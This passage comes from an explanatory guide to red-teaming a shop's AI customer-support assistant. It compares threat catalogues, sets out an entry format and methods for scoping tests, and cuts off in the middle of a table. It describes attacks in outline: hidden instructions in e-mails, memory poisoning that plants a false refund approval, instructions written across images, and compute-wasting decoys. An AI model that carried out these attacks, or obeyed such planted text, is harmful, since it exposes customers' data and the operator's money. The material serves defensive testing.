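The report's claim of novelty is also hard to check. MITRE counts seven new techniques that are unique to OpenClaw, but its table doesn't mark which seven. Some techniques in the table, such as poisoning an agent's memory and modifying its configuration, had been in ATLAS since September 2025 and could apply to almost any agent.

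The table is more useful where it names the weakness that a technique exploits. OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in a single memory, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The shop's customer notes would have the same weakness if they didn't record who first made each claim. MITRE's remedies for this weakness include hardening the memory and separating the agent's components. For three other techniques, including escape from the container to the host computer, MITRE described the remedies as still under investigation.

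### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes much shorter lists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023. Each entry describes one risk, gives examples and attack scenarios, and recommends ways to prevent it. Contributors propose the risks and decide the list by discussion and voting, so the ranking reflects their shared judgement rather than measured frequency. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first, which the security firm CrowdStrike takes as a sign of its severity.

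OWASP's 2025 list fits the four columns of the shop's grid fairly well. It has entries for disclosing sensitive information and for unbounded consumption, which covers runaway cost. "Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more power to act than it needs, would cover an assistant that can pay refunds it shouldn't. The heater advice belongs under "misinformation", which includes false answers that nobody deliberately provoked.

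OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It begins with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, and also covers tool misuse, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. The shop needs both lists because its assistant writes answers and takes actions.

The ten entries in an OWASP list are quick to read, but each has to be very broad. A tester who ticks off "prompt injection" may have tried only one chat message and no e-mails. New editions also come out far less often than releases of ATLAS. The lists do not explain how to organise a test, which OWASP covers in its separate Red Teaming Guide.

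Converting findings from one catalogue to another can lose detail. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* has a single category for prompt and input manipulation, which it maps to two entries in OWASP's first list, one in the list for agents and two in ATLAS. It labels this a mapping of whole domains. A team that used it to convert its results would know roughly which entries were related, but not which of them it had tested.

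### NIST's taxonomy

NIST publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The 2025 edition came out in March, about 14 months after the previous one. Specialists from government, universities and industry wrote it as a survey of attacks described in published research. It does not rate each attack by its use in real incidents.

NIST first separates predictive systems, such as a program that sorts images, from generative ones, such as a chatbot. It then classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private data or get it to do something its makers prohibit. These distinctions would help the shop describe the attackers it is defending against. But the survey doesn't cover accidental failures, and it isn't written as a checklist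 for a particular product.

NIST's main contribution is its definitions, although they have been controversial. Willison (2024) objected that the earlier edition treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition calls attacks that a user types in "direct prompting attacks". The dispute affects the numbers in a red-team report. Suppose the shop's testers succeed with six jailbreaks in the chat and two hidden instructions in e-mails. They could report two prompt injections or eight, depending on the definition, and a reader who saw only the total might assign the engineers to the wrong problem.

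### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) classifies the ways AI agents can fail, whether or not an attacker caused the failure. Microsoft's AI red team built it from its own tests of agents, input from colleagues elsewhere in the company and interviews with outside practitioners.

Microsoft's taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that already affected other AI systems but may matter more in an agent. For example, an attacker manipulating the order in which several agents work is a new security failure, while an agent misinterpreting an instruction is an older safety failure. The taxonomy describes each failure and its possible effects, and gives an example.

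This makes it a good companion to ATLAS for a system like the shop's assistant. For instance, the stored note that wrongly lists a customer as an electrician fits among the taxonomy's safety failures. However, the taxonomy has no equivalent of ATLAS's maturity levels, so readers can't easily tell the failures Microsoft has seen from those it expects. It also reflects only one company's experience and isn't updated monthly.

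### Two research catalogues

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts published attacks by the stage of development or deployment at which the attacker gains access. Jailbreaks, at one end, require only the chat window, while attacks during training, at the other, require influence over the data or the model itself. "Infusion attacks" fall in between, with the attacker slipping content into the material that the model receives with a request.

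The arrangement shows how much access each attack requires. The shop buys its model from a supplier, so it can test the chat, e-mails and help articles, but it can do little about the original training data except ask the supplier. A company that trains its own models would need to test the whole range.

*Attack Atlas*, by Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere (2024), covers a much narrower field. It classifies single inputs by the technique used to influence the model. An attacker may give a direct instruction, encode the request, use social pressure, overload the model with context or add specialised strings of characters. Testers who have run out of ideas can use the classification to see, for example, that they have tried only social pressure. It leaves out attacks that build up over several messages and what happens after an attack succeeds.

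The two papers describe different aspects of the same attack. CrowdStrike's scheme has separate sets of codes for how an injection is delivered and how it is worded. The shop could do the same by recording "e-mail" and "social pressure" in separate columns. Otherwise, ten differently worded messages in the chat might look like better coverage than one message through each of three entry points. Neither paper is updated after publication, so neither should be a team's only source for attacks on current agents.

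### One attack in seven catalogues

Suppose a stranger's e-mail contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant obeys it and includes another customer's address in its reply. The method is indirect prompt injection, but the catalogues put the attack in different categories.

| Catalogue | Where the method belongs | What determines its place |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS | A sub-technique of prompt injection | The attacker's method |
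| OWASP's list for language model applications | Part of the first entry, prompt injection | The weakness in the application |
| OWASP's list for agents | Mainly agent goal hijack | The effect on the agent |
| NIST's taxonomy | A class of its own, separate from direct prompting attacks | The attacker's access and goal |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | "Cross-domain prompt injection", an existing security failure | The kind of failure, and whether it is new with agents |
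| Verma and colleagues | An infusion attack | The stage at which the attacker gets in |
| *Attack Atlas* | No single place; it depends on the hidden text | The form of the input |

The leaked address needs an entry too. ATLAS lists data leakage as a separate technique, and OWASP lists the disclosure of sensitive information as a separate risk. One e-mail could therefore produce two entries in a report even if only one weakness was found. The shop should count the incident once and attach both labels to it.

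### Choosing a starting point

The OpenClaw community's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* applies a public catalogue to a specific product. It starts by stating which components are in scope, including the connections to messaging services and the marketplace for skills. It takes the names of the threats from ATLAS and uses data flow diagrams to tie them to the parts of OpenClaw.

A sensible choice for the shop would be ATLAS for attacks and Microsoft's taxonomy for failures that need no attacker. If it has only an afternoon, OWASP's lists are a better start than a hasty reading of ATLAS. The shop still needs its own grid, because no public catalogue could have included the possibility that a manager might switch on refunds by e-mail in November.

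| Use | Best starting point | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an attack and checking whether anyone has used it | MITRE's ATLAS | Little on failures without an attacker |
| Making a quick first review or briefing managers | OWASP's two lists | Broad entries, ranked by judgement |
| Agreeing on definitions for a policy or contract | NIST's taxonomy | Covers only deliberate attacks |
| Reviewing an agent's design for accidents as well as attacks | Microsoft's taxonomy | No grading of the evidence for each failure |
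| Working out which attacks are possible with a given level of access | Verma and colleagues | Research up to 2024 |
| Varying the inputs in a chat test | *Attack Atlas* | Single messages only |

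## Writing catalogue entries and finding the gaps

Each open cell in the shop's grid contains a single phrase, such as the one about a false note that staff have already approved a refund. A new tester couldn't work from that phrase, and an engineer wouldn't know what to fix. The shop needs a fuller entry for each case it takes seriously, with the same fields so that people can compare entries and see what is missing.

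### Microsoft's record format

Microsoft's AI red team uses a standard format, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology (a fixed set of parts and the relations between them). It has seven fields and links each mitigation to the weakness it addresses. The table applies the format to their example of an e-mail assistant that shows its user a malicious link.

| Field | What goes in it | The e-mail assistant |
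|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's e-mails |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate, hostile or not | A scammer who can send the user an e-mail |
| Tactic | The goal of one stage of the attack | Defence evasion |
| Technique | The general method | Indirect prompt injection |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the attack | Omitted here |
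| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell its operator's instructions from the user's data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malicious software, depending on the link |
| Mitigations | Measures against the weakness | Cleaning the input; training the model to rank its sources of instructions |

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assign a tactic in this example, but they give "Defence evasion" as the tactic for prompt injection in a case study about images.

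The scammer's exact e-mail belongs in the procedure, because it reproduces one attack on one product. An entry can list several techniques, weaknesses and impacts, and one weakness may need more than one mitigation. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the two mitigations in the table to reduce the risk without removing it.

The actor field allows for people with no hostile intent, which ATLAS does not. The rest of the vocabulary comes from security and fits such people badly. The case study of a chatbot talking to users in distress lists "defense evasion" as a tactic, although someone who mentions self-harm to a chatbot isn't evading anything. The record for gender bias in an image generator lists no tactic beyond access to the model. A team writing entries about ordinary users can reasonably leave the tactic blank.

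The weakness field needs the most care. Of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues publish in this format, three give poor safety training as the weakness and a fourth gives "model bias". An engineer couldn't tell from any of these descriptions what to change. The fifth, about the video-processing application, gives the catalogue number of a known software flaw, which the product's engineers fixed by updating the outdated component and isolating it from the network. Nobody can be that precise about the inside of a language model, but a team can often name a weakness in the software around it.

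### Fields for upkeep

Microsoft's format describes an attack as the testers found it, but someone reading the entry six months later will also want to know whether it is still true. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage other teams to treat the format as modular, and four fields are worth adding: the evidence, an owner, the date of the last test and the affected versions.

The evidence field records what someone has observed. ATLAS's maturity levels do this for attacks in general, but the shop needs to know about its own assistant. Three levels would probably be enough: someone thinks the attack is possible, a tester has reproduced it, or it has happened to a customer.

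An entry's owner should be someone who can change the faulty component. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the mitigations. An entry that names only the tester who found the fault may therefore never reach anyone who can fix it.

Recording a system's version is harder than it looks. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person used it, and the location, because laws differ. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The shop would also have to record the version of its instructions and the settings of its filters and tools.

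A longer reporting form helps the recipient sort and reproduce reports but makes people less likely to submit one. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared range from seven fields to 53. Their own form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and skips questions that don't apply. They haven't yet measured whether it brings in more or better reports. In an internal catalogue, the tester could fill in the system, technique, impact and date on the day of the test, and leave the weakness to the engineer who investigates it.

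A rule for what counts as success is also useful. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes the threat snapshot, a record of an agent at a single moment. It contains the full text that the model receives, the place where the attacker's text enters, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1. Such a rule settles in advance whether an assistant passes if it offers a refund but fails to pay it, so two testers can't disagree about this afterwards. But one snapshot covers only one call to the model, so an attack through the shop's notes would need at least two, one for when the assistant writes the false note and one for when it pays.

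### A complete entry for the shop

All the details below are invented. The entry expands the cell for stored notes and wrongly paid refunds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | False approval in the customer notes |
| Also reported as | "The approved-refund trick"; "note poisoning" |
| System | The support assistant, with customer notes and the refund tool in chat |
| Actor | A fraudster who can write e-mails and use the chat, or an honest customer who misunderstood a member of staff |
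| Tactics | Persistence, then impact (blank for the honest customer) |
| Techniques | Poisoning the agent's memory, then misusing its refund tool |
| Procedure | In a separate file with restricted access |
| Weaknesses | Notes don't show who made a claim; the payment software doesn't check for staff approval |
| Impact | The shop pays a refund of up to 200 euros that it doesn't owe |
| Counts as success | The payment software accepts the refund; a mere promise in the chat is a near miss |
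| Mitigations | Label every note with its source; make the payment software look up approvals in the staff system |
| Evidence | Testers reproduced it in a copy of the system, in 3 of 20 attempts |
| Owners | The assistant's developer for the notes; the payments engineer for the approval check |
| Last tested | 14 September 2026 |
| Affected versions | Instructions version 12 with the supplier's August model; earlier versions unknown |
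| Test again when | The model, the notes or the refund settings change |

An employee might tell a customer by phone that the shop will "look into" a refund. The customer then writes to the assistant that an employee promised one, and the assistant stores this as an approval. The shop loses as much money as it would to a fraudster, through the same two weaknesses.

The entry has two owners because each can repair only one of the weaknesses. The approval check would stop the loss even if the notes were wrong. But if the payments engineer closed the entry once the check was in place, false notes would still give the assistant wrong information about other things, such as whether a customer is an electrician.

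### From 932 papers to 507 kinds of attack

Even careful entries won't show which kinds of attack nobody has written about. In 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for such gaps in the published research, using a grid much larger than the shop's.

The researchers began with 932 papers about attacks on language models already in use, which they took from a public database run by Promptfoo, a maker of testing software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and listed every specific attack that each one introduced or cited, for a total of 6,366 mentions. The researchers standardised the names and merged repeated mentions, which left 2,521 groups. They then matched the groups to the finest categories, or "leaves", of a tree-shaped taxonomy, first by exact name and then by similar spelling, and had Gemini compare the descriptions of the rest. After a manual review,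 they dropped 161 groups, many of which were broad labels, measures or attacks on other kinds of software.

The finished taxonomy has 507 leaves, of which 401 are attacks from the papers. The other 106 come from reasoning about possible threats and from security literature outside the collection. They mark gaps in the papers' coverage, as empty rows in a catalogue do, so it would be inaccurate to cite all 507 as attacks that the papers demonstrated. Jailbreaking accounts for 316 leaves, prompt injection for 47, and service disruption for 26.

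### A grid of targets and defences

The researchers also placed the leaves in a grid of 24 cells. Its four rows, which draw on STRIDE, are the attacker's targets: getting past the model's safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. An attack that makes a model write malicious code belongs in the first row because output filters might stop it, while an attack that makes an agent run such code belongs in the second because it calls for limits on what the agent can do.

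The six columns are techniques, each of which the researchers define by the defence that would stop it. The shop examples are invented.

| Technique | A defence that would stop it | What it might look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always ranks its operator's instructions above the user's | A customer tells the assistant to ignore the refund rules |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social pressure | A customer invents a family emergency |
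| Obfuscation | A model that sees through every disguise | A customer encodes a forbidden request |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and sound | Nothing, while the assistant accepts only text |
| Indirect injection | A model that keeps operator, user and outside data apart | An e-mail contains a hidden instruction |
| Model internals | Protections in the design of the model and its surroundings | An eavesdropper guesses a reply from the sizes of its encrypted pieces |

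Sorting attacks by the defence they get past gives engineers more useful results. If persuasion keeps working and obfuscation keeps failing, the shop knows which protection to ask its supplier about. If it grouped attacks by topic, it would learn only that the assistant will sometimes write abuse and sometimes give away refunds. The taxonomy in MLCommons (2026) similarly classifies jailbreak prompts by how they manipulate the model, regardless of the harm they cause. It also assigns each prompt to exactly one category, so a tester can draw a balanced sample and the totals add up.

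Real attacks don't always fit one category. A hidden instruction in a document may have to get past both the boundary between sources and the model's safety training before the model produces anything harmful. Microsoft's format suits such attacks better because an entry can list several techniques. The shop could list every technique an attack uses and mark one as the main technique for counting.

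### What the benchmarks miss

The researchers then read the documentation of six public benchmarks and marked the cells each one tests. They concentrated on HarmBench, which tests whether attacks can draw harmful replies from models, and on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against instructions hidden in outside content.

| Benchmark | Cells it covers |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | Getting past safety training by obfuscation and persuasion, and partly by plain instructions and other media |
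| InjecAgent | Hijacking and extracting information, both by indirect injection |
| AgentDojo | Hijacking and extracting information, both by indirect injection |

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover six of the 24 cells, or four not counting the two that HarmBench covers only partly. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells. The researchers present the three main benchmarks as having no cell in common, but in their own detailed mapping InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares none with the others. The total of six is still correct. A developer who runs both agent benchmarks instead of one gains more test cases but covers no new cell.

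None of the six benchmarks tests for service disruption. Such attacks are easy to miss because the model may answer correctly while wasting a lot of compute. In the OverThink attack, someone plants decoy puzzles in public content, and a reasoning model works through them. All six benchmarks judge what the model writes, and none records the time or money it used.

The researchers go further and state that service disruption has no public benchmark coverage at all, which is too strong. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) measured how often ordinary requests, such as those for enormous lists or whole books, push a model to a limit of 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They tested nine kinds of request on nine models and found that a fixed reminder to be concise reduced the problem for most of the models. The Palo Alto Networks researchers cite this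 work as a source of attacks in the row they call untested. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) also describe their work, *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, as a benchmark. Bazinska and colleagues include denial of service among six attacker goals and report that their ten test scenarios cover all six. The six audited benchmarks do have this gap, but a team that wants to test this row can start from these papers.

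The figures for such attacks need qualifying too. The researchers cite OverThink's 46-fold increase in tokens as a sign of the danger. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), that is the maximum for a version that works with any context, and the version tailored to its context reached at most 7.8-fold. The survey adds that when an attack runs until the system cuts it off, the reported increase depends largely on the operator's limit. Suppose the shop's assistant normally uses 200 tokens for a reply and stops at 5,000. An attack that reaches the limit uses 25 times the normal number of tokens. If the shop lowers the limit to 1,000, the same attack uses only five times the normal number. An entry for runaway cost should therefore state the limit in force during the test.

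### How far to trust the count

Two experts reviewed 200 of the classifications Gemini made by comparing descriptions and judged 184 (92%) correct. In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the right branch of the taxonomy but the wrong leaf. Accuracy was lower for information disclosure, where 11 of 15 were correct. The overall figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. In a separate exercise with 115 items, one expert accepted 92% of Gemini's choices, while another accepted 72% because they insisted on the most specific leaf.

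An expert read 13 of the papers to find what Gemini had missed. Gemini had listed 76 of the 85 attacks that these papers described in enough detail, a recall of 89.4%, and everything it listed was a real attack. All nine that it missed were lesser-known methods, some of which appeared in the same paragraph as well-known ones that it listed. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that a catalogue compiled this way will underrepresent obscure attacks, which testers are least likely to think of on their own.

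Relying on a single database is another limitation. The database contained only eight of the 26 relevant papers that an independent survey cited. The researchers found that the taxonomy still included the techniques from the other 18, because later papers had cited them. That is reassuring about published techniques, but the search can't reveal an attack that criminals use and nobody has described in an English-language preprint.

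These errors hardly affect the audit of the benchmarks, since people did that part by hand. The result depends far more on whether one counts cells or leaves. The six covered cells are a quarter of the grid, but they hold about 80% of the leaves, because most research concerns jailbreaks. The researchers prefer to count cells, since a rarely studied threat may still be serious. But their method gives every cell the same weight, however dangerous or unlikely its attacks are. Neither percentage measures how much of the shop's own risk a benchmark would cover.

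### Merging names and choosing a level of detail

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is an attack that uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. It appeared under 29 names across 376 papers, so counting names would have counted one attack as 29.

Merging by name alone causes the opposite error. The researchers reviewed suspicious duplicates and found 16 cases in which different methods shared a name. A better test is whether two reports involve the same technique and the same weakness, so that one repair would stop both. The merged entry should keep the old names, as the shop's entry does, or someone searching for one of them will conclude that the attack is new and file it again.

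Deciding how finely to divide the entries is harder. The researchers had two experts independently classify 115 attacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 classify 200 attacks that Gemini had already sorted.

| Level | Number of categories | Agreement between the experts | Agreement between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| Cell | 24 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Target | 4 | Not reported | 94.5% |

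People and models agree less about where an attack belongs when the categories are finer. Categories that are too broad hide differences. Sixty of the leaves each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the leaf for manipulated images contains 126 attacks, which the researchers would like to divide into four groups. A sensible rule for the shop is to split an entry when its parts need different repairs or tests. Ten wordings of the same e-mail can share an entry, but hidden instructions in e-mails and in suppliers' help articles should have separate entries because different people can write to those channels.

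### Keeping empty cells and retiring old entries

Five of the 24 cells contained no leaves. The researchers think two are empty because an attacker would have to defeat two defences at once, and that the other three reflect gaps in the collection. One of those three covers extracting information by indirect injection, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test. Another covers disrupting a service through images or sound. The papers described such attacks, but the sorting had put them in neighbouring cells.

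An empty cell can therefore mean that an attack is impossible, that nobody has looked for it, or that somebody filed it elsewhere. The team should record which applies, and separately mark cells that testers tried without success. It should search the neighbouring cells for the attack before declaring a gap.

The shop should also hesitate to strike a whole column, such as "model internals", just because it rents its model. By the researchers' count, only six of the 507 leaves require access to the hardware or to a model's weights (the numbers set during training). Bullwinkel and colleagues mention an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that reconstructed encrypted replies from the lengths of their tokens. The attack did not exploit the model itself, and only a more secure way of transmitting the data could prevent it.

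Old entries cause the opposite problem, because they make a catalogue look more complete than current knowledge justifies. The Palo Alto Networks collection, for example, ends on 10 April 2026 and is presented as a snapshot. A working catalogue needs a routine for handling entries whose evidence is out of date. If the supplier replaces the model, results from the old one may no longer hold, and the shop should mark those entries as untested on the new version until someone repeats the tests.

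An entry can be retired when the feature it depends on no longer exists. A failed attack is a poor reason to retire one, because it rules out only one wording. If the shop stopped keeping customer notes, it could retire the entry on false approvals and record the date and the reason. It should still keep the text, because someone may bring the notes back for a loyalty scheme two years later and could see from the old entry that they need to add the approval check first.

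## Choosing what to test and instructing the testers

A catalogue holds more entries than a single exercise can test. The shop has 13 open cells, each with room for several entries. If it can pay for 20 days of testing, its team has to use the catalogue to set a scope that fits. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends stating which models and systems the testers will examine, which kinds of test they will run and what they must leave alone. Some of these exclusions come from legal limits, but most scoping choices are about how to use the testing time.

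According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, existing practice suggests that the main aim of red teaming is coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". The team can't achieve that in twenty days, so it can either try a little of everything or test a few things thoroughly. Either choice is defensible if the team's report shows what it didn't test.

### The model or everything around it

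Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. They say it began as a way of challenging the assumptions behind a plan, but AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. That search misses the software around the model, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life. The questions for the shop are invented.

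| Stage | What the red team examines | A question for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI at all | Would a better order-tracking page answer most customers? |
| Design | How parts could interact badly and how people might rely on them too much | Does anyone see a refund before the assistant pays it? |
| Data | Where the data comes from and who could tamper with it | Who can edit the suppliers' help articles? |
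| Development | Outside software and the security of the developers' tools | Which outside packages does the assistant depend on? |
| Deployment | Failed updates and unexpected load | What happens to open refunds if an update fails halfway? |
| Maintenance | Gradual changes, and whether monitoring catches them | Would anyone notice refunds creeping up month by month? |
| Retirement | Leftover data and work that still depends on the system | Who deletes the customer notes? |

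Many of these questions can be answered without an attack. A manager, a lawyer and someone from customer service could work through the first two rows in an afternoon, and Majumdar and colleagues want such people involved.

Their paper criticizes exercises that stop at the model but doesn't count them. The criticism has some support elsewhere, since most of the researchers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single questions and answers. But by October 2024 Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and many of those products were complete applications, so the criticism probably fits academic research better than the practice of at least one large company. The broad definition would also make the statement "we red-teamed it" even less informative to a customer than it is now, because red teaming would include asking whether the shop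 needs an assistant.

The best reason to test whole systems is that some attacks are possible only against them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers first used injected prompts, in a language with little training data, to learn which internal functions an application had. They then planted an instruction in outside content, which led the application to write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it sent out private user data. A test of the model alone might have shown that it obeyed planted instructions, but not that the application had functions an attacker could exploit.

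Testing the model alone still has advantages. A flaw in a model can affect every product built on it, so fixing it once protects many customers. These tests also take less work, because nobody has to set up a copy of the shop with fake orders and payments. Majumdar and colleagues want model tests to find the limits of a model's abilities and the unusual cases where it behaves unexpectedly, and to inform the wider work.

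The right balance depends on who is testing. The model's supplier has good reason to concentrate on the model. The shop should ask the supplier for its test results and spend most of its own 20 days on the refund tool, the notes and the help articles, which nobody else will test.

### OWASP's four phases

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that red teaming of generative AI is fragmented, and cites a recommendation to adopt structured stages like those in cybersecurity. OWASP has one such structure, with four phases that start with the model and move outwards.

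| Phase | What it tests | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model by itself, including bias, robustness and its trained refusals | Put heater questions to the supplier's model without the shop's instructions |
| Implementation | The operator's instructions, the filters and the documents the model consults | Repeat the questions with the shop's instructions and help articles in place |
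| System | The other components and their connections to the model | Check that the payment software refuses a refund of 201 euros |
| Runtime | People, other AI systems and business processes during real use | See whether staff believe a note that says "approved" |

Testing the bare model and the complete assistant separately helps show where a failure comes from. If the bare model gives dangerous heater advice and the complete assistant doesn't, the help articles are probably correcting it, and an outdated article could bring the danger back. OWASP gives the example of a reply containing an image link, which can send private data to a stranger's server when the user's browser loads the picture. It recommends controlling what the model writes and cleaning web addresses in the surrounding software. Testing at both levels shows how much protection each measure provides.

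Attacks that worked on the model usually make good test cases for the system too. But to test a content filter, for instance, it may be quicker to write a forbidden text by hand and send it through the filter than to get the model to produce one.

The guide's checklists are less useful for planning. The one for the model phase alone has 68 tasks, including "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", which would be hard to schedule. The boundaries between phases are also loose. Recovering the operator's instructions appears under the model phase, although those instructions belong to the implementation. OWASP describes its lists of techniques as concise, not as worked-out methods. The shop would do better to draft its scope from its own grid and then read the checklists for anything it missed.

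### Which attackers, and how much they know

A scope should name the people the testers will imitate. For the shop, these might be a fraudster with a customer account, a stranger who knows only the e-mail address, a careless supplier and an ordinary customer with a faulty heater. Imitating the wrong person can give misleading results, because an attack that is easy for a supplier may be impossible for a stranger.

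The testers' access matters as much. In a black-box test they see only what an outsider would see, while in a grey-box test they have some inside knowledge, such as the assistant's instructions. An assumed-breach test begins as though the attacker had already got past the first defences. OWASP thinks grey-box and assumed-breach tests may be more valuable when a system is closely tied to a company's business processes.

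For example, a black-box tester targeting the customer notes must first persuade the assistant to write a false note, and could spend three days trying without success. In an assumed-breach test, someone puts the false note in the file and checks whether the assistant acts on it. This gives an answer within minutes, but doesn't show how easily a stranger could plant the note.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes combining these approaches in government-led exercises at leading US AI companies. In the first rounds, the attackers would have full access to the system, knowledge of its defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time. If well-informed attackers fail, the defences are probably good, whereas an outsider may fail only because they don't know the system. The later rounds show how much of the danger depends on inside knowledge. A small team could run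 two rounds, one with the assistant's instructions and logs and one without.

Some attackers are more capable than any red team the shop could hire. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which is about protecting AI laboratories, finds that commercial red teaming is generally available for tests against persistent criminal-style groups outside government and some highly capable institutions. It offers little assurance against the top category of attackers, whose abilities far exceed those of conventional red teams. A laboratory whose model a state might steal has to take this limit seriously, but the shop can reasonably exclude such attackers in one sentence. The shop is more likely to run an exercise with too few people or too many forbidden attacks, which according to *AI Security Priorities* can produce a false sense of security.

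### Leaving out hopeless attacks and starting with simple ones

Attacks encoded in base64 aren't worth trying on a model too weak to read base64, and Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harms. A small model is likely to know only the basics of cybersecurity or of chemical and biological weapons, so testers may not need to assess whether it could help someone in these fields.

Checking whether the model can read encoded text is safer than guessing. The shop's tester could ask it to decode a harmless sentence, which takes a minute, and drop the whole family of encoding attacks if it fails. The tester should record the result and the model's version in the scope, because a more capable replacement may read the encoding easily. If the model does decode the sentence, this shows only that the attack is possible, and the tester still has to try it.

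Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritising simple techniques and attacks on the whole system. Researchers have studied optimised attacks such as GCG extensively, but these need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Real attackers tend to use easier methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages, possibly designed to fool a phishing detector, whose creators used tricks like cropping, masking and stretching a logo. Simple techniques also worked for Microsoft's team. A model that reads images usually refused a harmful request typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions across a picture.

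"Simple" here should mean easy for the attacker to carry out. Microsoft's PyRIT software can run attacks that span several messages, so an attack that once needed a patient expert may now need only someone who can install a program. The shop's testers should therefore begin with plain requests, repeated requests and the same request through another channel, then run whatever attacks free tools can automate. They can leave mathematically optimised inputs until last.

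### When to test and when to stop

The shop will waste the least work if it finds out that the assistant shouldn't control refunds before anyone connects the payment software. Majumdar and colleagues object to testing only what a company has already built. Some tests need a finished system, however, so the shop needs at least a discussion at the design stage and an exercise before launch. OWASP also expects a company to check a model for tampering when acquiring it, check the data during any training, and attack the running application once it is in service.

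*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions gave human testers anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks. One exercise also limited each message to 30 words, and a common automated method stops after 20 queries. Such limits make results easier to compare but make some failures impossible to find. For example, a 30-minute exercise can't reveal that a false note from Monday leads to a refund on Friday.

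Testers could not prove the shop's assistant safe, however long they worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a more modest goal from computer security: making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. They recommend repeatedly attacking and repairing a system until it withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models.

When the shop compares an attack's cost with its gain, it should estimate what the attack costs to repeat as well as what it cost to discover. If a tester needs three days of skilled work to obtain one refund of 200 euros, a fraudster would seem to have better uses for the time. But if those three days produce a wording that works in a hundred chats, they bring in 20,000 euros. The comparison doesn't work for dangerous heater advice, because the customer who receives it is not trying to gain anything. For that risk, the team could decide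 in advance how many ordinary questions to ask and how many bad answers, if any, it would accept.

A sensible rule is to stop testing a cell when its days run out, or earlier if the testers find a serious weakness that needs repair before they can learn much from further tests. Any days saved go to the next cell on the list. The team should write the rule down before it starts, since otherwise it may keep searching the cells where it expects trouble until it finds something, and stop early on the rest.

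### Thirteen cells and twenty days

To choose which cells to test, the shop rates each one from 1 to 5 on severity (how bad the harm would be) and reachability (how easily someone could cause it through that channel), then multiplies the two ratings.

All the scores are invented. Unsafe advice gets a severity of 5 because it could injure someone. Disclosure of a customer's data gets 4, a wrongly paid refund 3 and runaway cost 2. Chat gets 5 for reachability because any visitor can use it, and e-mails get 4. Stored notes get 3, since a stranger's text has to pass through the assistant first, and help articles get 2, since only staff and two suppliers can write them.

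The team spends three days on each of the six highest-ranking cells and keeps the other two of its 20 days for unguided search, in which testers may look for anything. The last column shows what would happen if the managers gave unsafe advice a severity of only 3, perhaps because they believe few customers would follow it.

| Cell | Severity × reachability | Score and decision | If unsafe advice had severity 3 |
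|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, unsafe advice | 5 × 5 | 25, test | 15, test |
| Chat, data disclosed | 4 × 5 | 20, test | 20, test |
| E-mails, unsafe advice | 5 × 4 | 20, test | 12, test |
| E-mails, data disclosed | 4 × 4 | 16, test | 16, test |
| Chat, refund wrongly paid | 3 × 5 | 15, test | 15, test |
| Stored notes, unsafe advice | 5 × 3 | 15, test | 9, untested |
| Stored notes, data disclosed | 4 × 3 | 12, untested | 12, test |
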